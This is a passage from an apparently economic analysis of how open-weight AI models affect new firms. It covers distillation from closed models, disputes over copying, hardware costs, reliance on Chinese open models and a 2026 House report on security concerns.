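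A model trained on another model's answers may pick up its style without its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models hardly improved on tests of factual accuracy and reasoning unless the training examples covered the task. Later results, including DeepSeek's, suggest that models learn much more when they are given many examples and those examples include the original model's written reasoning.

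Closed developers object to customers using their models' answers to build competing models, and the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers argue that copying lets others benefit from research they did not pay for, and that the copies may lack the original's safeguards. Critics reply that these developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission.

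If Anthropic is right, the gap between open and closed models is small partly because open developers have access to closed models that their developers are trying to cut off. Moonshot, which makes the best open model, is among the companies Anthropic accused. Nobody outside these firms knows how much worse Moonshot's models would be without data from closed models. A distilled model also can't easily surpass the model it learns from, which would help explain why open models stay some months behind closed ones.

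The founders could in principle apply the same idea to their competitor by subscribing to the incumbent's bookkeeping software, uploading invented invoices and recording how it sorts them. This would reveal part of what the incumbent had learned from ten years of ledgers. The smaller Chinese search engine in an earlier section similarly improved its suggestions by borrowing the leader's. The incumbent's terms would probably forbid this, and the founders would have to guess which unusual suppliers to ask about.

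### Open source and new firms

The best evidence on whether openness leads to new firms concerns software in general. *Open source software and global entrepreneurship* (Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, 2023) compares countries by how much their residents contributed to open-source projects on GitHub. Countries whose contributions grew had more new technology ventures in the following year. Because a growing technology sector could cause both, the paper uses instrumental variables, a method that considers only changes in contributions whose causes are unrelated to starting firms. The new ventures also tended to be of higher quality and more focused on global markets.

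This agrees with Norbäck and Persson's prediction that entrants should be more productive where many people take part in open-source communities. However, their prediction was for data-intensive industries, which the study does not separate from others. The study also found that open source adds to a country's existing advantages, such as skilled people and capital, and does not replace them. If the same is true of firms, open models will most help founders who already have the other things they need, including data.

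The study measures contributions to open-source software, which is different from downloading a finished model. A founder who spends two years contributing to a machine learning library gains skills, a reputation and contacts that downloading Qwen does not provide.

The effect of open models on entry is harder to measure because a release reaches every country and industry on the same day, leaving no group without access for comparison. Researchers could compare industries by how useful open models are to them, as they did with exposure to AI after 2022, but closed models were improving at the same time in the same industries. Bena and colleagues counted start-ups that depend on outside AI models but did not report how many of those models were open.

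A release can also help established firms. The economist Daniel Rock found that after Google published TensorFlow, its machine learning software, in 2015, market value rose at American companies whose staff already had AI skills. These were listed companies rather than new entrants, and the free software made their existing staff more valuable.

### What a founder can get from an open model

The table sets what an open model gives the founders beside what they still have to find.

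| Need | What an open model supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Knowledge of language, code and tax rules | The last few months of progress |
| Adaptation | Parameters the founders can train further | Labeled examples from real shops |
| Customers' records | Nothing | Ledgers, which customers have to bring |
| Usage data | Nothing from other firms' users | Corrections, which start with the first customer |
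| Computing power | Freedom to choose any supplier | The machines, or the money to rent them |

Running the largest open models takes expensive hardware. Wallstreetcn reports that the largest Chinese open model of early 2026 has 2.78 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just holding it in memory would take about 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. At about $29,000 per chip, the price implied by Meta's purchases, the chips would cost about $1 million, not including electricity. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1 percent of downloads of models whose size is known, while those with fewer than 1 billion, which run on a laptop, account for 83 percent.

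The three-month lag applies to models that most entrants can't run themselves. They could rent one from a hosting company, which is still better for them than using a closed model because several companies can host the same open model and compete on price. Or they could run a smaller model on their own machines and accept a longer lag. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year earlier.

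Usage data may become a larger advantage for closed developers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes how closed developers could pull ahead in one area by training continuously on feedback from their own users. A developer that publishes its parameters gets no such feedback from the copies other people run. An application firm does see how its own customers behave. Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor competes with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, built a coding model on one of Moonshot's Kimi models in 2026 and trained it further on programming work. Anysphere already had many users before it built the model, so the open model supplemented its user data rather than replacing it.

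### Reliance on Chinese developers

Most of the open models that entrants build on come from a few Chinese companies. Lambert and Brand (2026) examined about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since widened their lead. Long cites Hugging Face's finding that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on its platform. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organizations published were versions of Chinese models that they had trained further, compressed or adapted to particular chips.

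On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models, which the cybersecurity news site The Record covers in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

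The risk depends partly on how a firm uses the model. Alibaba would receive the customers' ledgers if the founders paid it to run Qwen, but not if they ran the model on their own computers. But without the training data, the founders can't check what Alibaba trained the model to do, and a hidden flaw could affect their software wherever they run the model. They would have the same problem with an open model from an American company that kept its training data secret.

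By Raschka's figures, losing access to new Chinese models would increase the lag of the best open model from about three months to six. The lag would grow gradually, since the founders would keep the models they had already downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fall another day behind each day until an American or European model overtook it. The supply of American open models has recently improved. Amazon released Ergo on December 1, and Mozilla wrote in September that a major American developer had returned to open weights. Mozilla also wrote that Washington had debated banning open weights and decided against it.

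A narrower rule, such as the proposed bar on federal contract work, would affect the founders only if their customers included federal contractors. Even then, they might find it hard to comply, because a shop's software could run on a model with an American name that someone had made from a Chinese one. The founders would have to trace each model's origins to find out.
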